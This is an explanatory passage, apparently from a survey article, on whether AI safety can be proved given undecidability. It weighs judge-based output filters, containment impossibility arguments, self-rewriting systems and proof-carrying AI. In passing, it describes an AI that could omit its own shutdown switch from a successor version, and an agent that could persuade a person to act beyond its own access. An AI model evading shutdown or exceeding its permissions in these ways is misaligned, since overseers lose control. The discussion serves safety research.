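This program never returns an output that the judge rejects, and the proof does not depend on how M works. If all of M's outputs are acceptable, the filtered version gives the same answers. So if a program can judge each output separately, every safe system has an equivalent that is provably safe, though it takes longer to run because it must also run the judge.

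Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs have a fixed maximum size, so that every input can be tried. If inputs can be any size, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program ever produces a particular output, even among programs that always halt.

Melo and colleagues suggest making an AI system halt with either a step counter or a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter is safer because it stops the system whatever its objective. The penalty works only if the system really pursues the objective its developers wrote down, which is one of the things to be verified.

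Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system safe. Someone could build a provably harmful system by using the same filter with the judge's answers reversed.

### Demands for certainty and complete prediction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued more generally in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that nobody can fully verify mathematical proofs, software or intelligent agents, because any verifier would itself need to be verified, and so on without end.

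This argument assumes that verification must provide complete certainty. By that standard, nobody has verified anything, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Independent checks make errors less likely but do not end the regress. An article in Scientific American nevertheless cited Yampolskiy's later work as showing that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. The article relied partly on his claim that people do not understand how today's AI systems work. That claim describes the present state of research, which can change, and no theorem implies it.

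Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as the ability both to predict all of an AI's actions and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Including prediction makes the definition much more demanding. Someone playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can be sure they will all be legal, because a simple routine checks each one.

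Haider also argues from Gödel's theorem that an AI cannot carry out some commands, such as "Disobey this order", without contradiction. But an AI that ignores an impossible order has not escaped control. Haider uses Löb's theorem to argue that safety is unverifiable, but the theorem limits a system that has to trust reasoning as strong as its own. People who check the system from outside can use stronger axioms than the system does.

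Another of Haider's concerns, that an AI might not preserve its own off switch, is more serious, though it does not come from undecidability. Nate Soares and colleagues found in 2015 that an AI designed to be indifferent to being shut down would have no reason to keep the switch, and might leave it out of a new version of itself if including it took any effort. Haider concludes that people should give up on perfect containment and put their resources into managing risk, which is reasonable advice even if the impossibility argument fails.

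Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also use the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general AI. They suggest relying on AI agents with different goals to keep one another in check. To test this, they had language models debate ten ethical questions, and found that open models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary ones. The experiment measured differences of opinion, so it provides little evidence that a group of such agents would prevent harm. The impossibility claim has the same gap as the earlier ones, because developers can still prove that a universal machine never takes certain actions even when some of its other behaviour is undecidable.

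### Systems that rewrite themselves

The most detailed recent argument concerns AI that modifies its own program. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that one can in principle check a finite system at a single moment, but argues that no algorithm can tell whether the system will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

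The theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that the question remains undecidable even if we already know that the current program is safe.

The paper's own example shows that this inference is mistaken. A program counts as safe if it halts on every input, and the rule turns each program into one that halts on no input except possibly 0, so the successor is never safe. No algorithm can determine whether the present program is safe, but anyone who knows that it is can tell that its safety will not last.

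The conclusion does hold for some other rules. For example, a harmless program might carry the text of another program p, and its successor might run p and then do harm. Predicting whether the successor is safe would require solving the halting problem. But this is the same construction as `halt_harm`, and it requires a system that would adopt any program.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument therefore depends on equating general intelligence with unrestricted self-modification. People cannot rewrite their brains at will, but nobody concludes from this that human intelligence is narrow. A system could also be free to rewrite everything except a filter that blocks any output the judge rejects. Its behaviour might keep changing for ever, but it would never return a rejected output. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes avoids the theorem but removes some capacity for self-improvement.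 Another option is to require a proof of safety before each change takes effect. The system must then wait for the check, and will sometimes have to give up a safe improvement because the proof is too long.

In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita points out that even for finite machines, no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on every possible finite hardware configuration. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But the theorem, again, rules out only a method that works for every property. For example, the proof for the filter is the same on a large computer as on a small one.

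Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI that adequately supervises another must be as general as the system it supervises, and therefore just as hard to verify. This is true if the supervisor has to predict everything the system might do, but not if the system has to supply proofs for the supervisor to check. Lean's kernel, for example, can check proofs from AI systems that are far more capable than it is.

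The argument's point about testing applies best to current practice. Any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untried, and a system could pass every test while behaving badly on an untried input. If the system changes between rounds of testing, it could do this in every round. Proofs can avoid this problem because they can cover infinitely many inputs, but developers of large AI models rely mostly on tests.

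### Neural networks and agents

A standard neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations each time it runs, so a single pass always halts. Because its inputs also have a fixed maximum size, determining whether any input leads to a given kind of output is a finite problem, and Rice's theorem does not apply.

There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. If a language model reads 1,000 fragments of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Melo and colleagues mention a better method, which divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple linear formula and examines one region at a time. But large networks can have an enormous number of regions. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.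 They still verified some properties of small networks, with 300 units each, designed to help drones avoid collisions.

A language model produces text by running its network repeatedly, adding one fragment each time, until it produces a marker that ends the text. The network is not guaranteed to produce this marker, so developers set a maximum length. Some reasoning methods make the model think for longer by replacing the end marker with the word "Wait".

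An agent comes much closer to an arbitrary program, because it can write and run code, store notes in files and call itself repeatedly. If someone asks an agent to run a program and send an email when the program finishes, whether the agent ever sends the email depends on whether the program halts. A one-hour limit makes the question finite again, but nobody could check everything the agent might do in an hour. Its behaviour also depends on replies from people and websites, which are not part of its program.

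Developers can still restrict what an agent does. An agent without access to a bank account cannot transfer money from it, however unpredictable its reasoning is. But the agent might persuade someone else to make the transfer, and each restriction makes the agent less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the extreme case of an AI sealed off from all communication, which would be useless.

### Defining harm

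The proof about `halt_harm` treats harm as a named routine, but nobody has a definition of harm that a program could apply reliably. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it counts as harm to insult people, lie to them or trespass on their property. Almost any action *could* lead to harm, so a definition also has to state how likely the harm must be. If the threshold is too low, the machine will not be able to do anything.

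The problem of defining harm is independent of undecidability. An oracle for the halting problem could determine whether a program ever calls a given routine, but people would still have to decide which routines were harmful. A perfect definition of harm would not make `halt_harm` any easier to predict.

A proof based on the wrong definition can do harm if people trust it. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of maximising happiness destroys all life and runs simulations of happy thoughts instead. A proof that this AI would achieve its goal could be correct.

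Harm also depends on circumstances that a filter may not detect. The same chemistry lesson could help a student or a poisoner, and a series of acceptable outputs can add up to something harmful. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty of their design. Some companies already use classifiers to block harmful outputs from language models. These serve the same purpose as the judge without a formal definition of harm, but because they are trained on examples, nobody can guarantee that they will block every harmful output.

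### AI with safety proofs

Some researchers think people should rely on powerful AI only if it comes with a proof of safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that requiring such proofs is the only way to keep artificial general intelligence under control. They proposed that AI systems turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary programs and find proofs about them. People would not need to understand the proofs, since a simple checker could verify them, and special hardware would run only programs that came with a proof. Undecidability is no obstacle to this plan, because the hardware would reject any program whose safety nobody had proved. Melo and colleagues see their own proposal as supporting the plan.

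In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general framework for such guarantees, with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The proof can show only that, according to the model, the probability of an unacceptable effect is below some limit.

Critics focus on the model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies directly only to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to prove much about the most worrying threats. For example, proving that an AI will not help start a pandemic would require a reliable model of human biology and of how people would use the AI's advice. The proof would also depend on measurements of the world, which may be incomplete or out of date.

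Another objection was that proofs like seL4's took a lot of work. This matters less than it did in 2024, because AI systems can now write formal proofs millions of lines long. But these systems have succeeded in mathematics, where the statement to be proved is already precise. Proofs of safety are therefore most practical for requirements that are equally precise, such as that an agent's software never sends data to an address outside an approved list.
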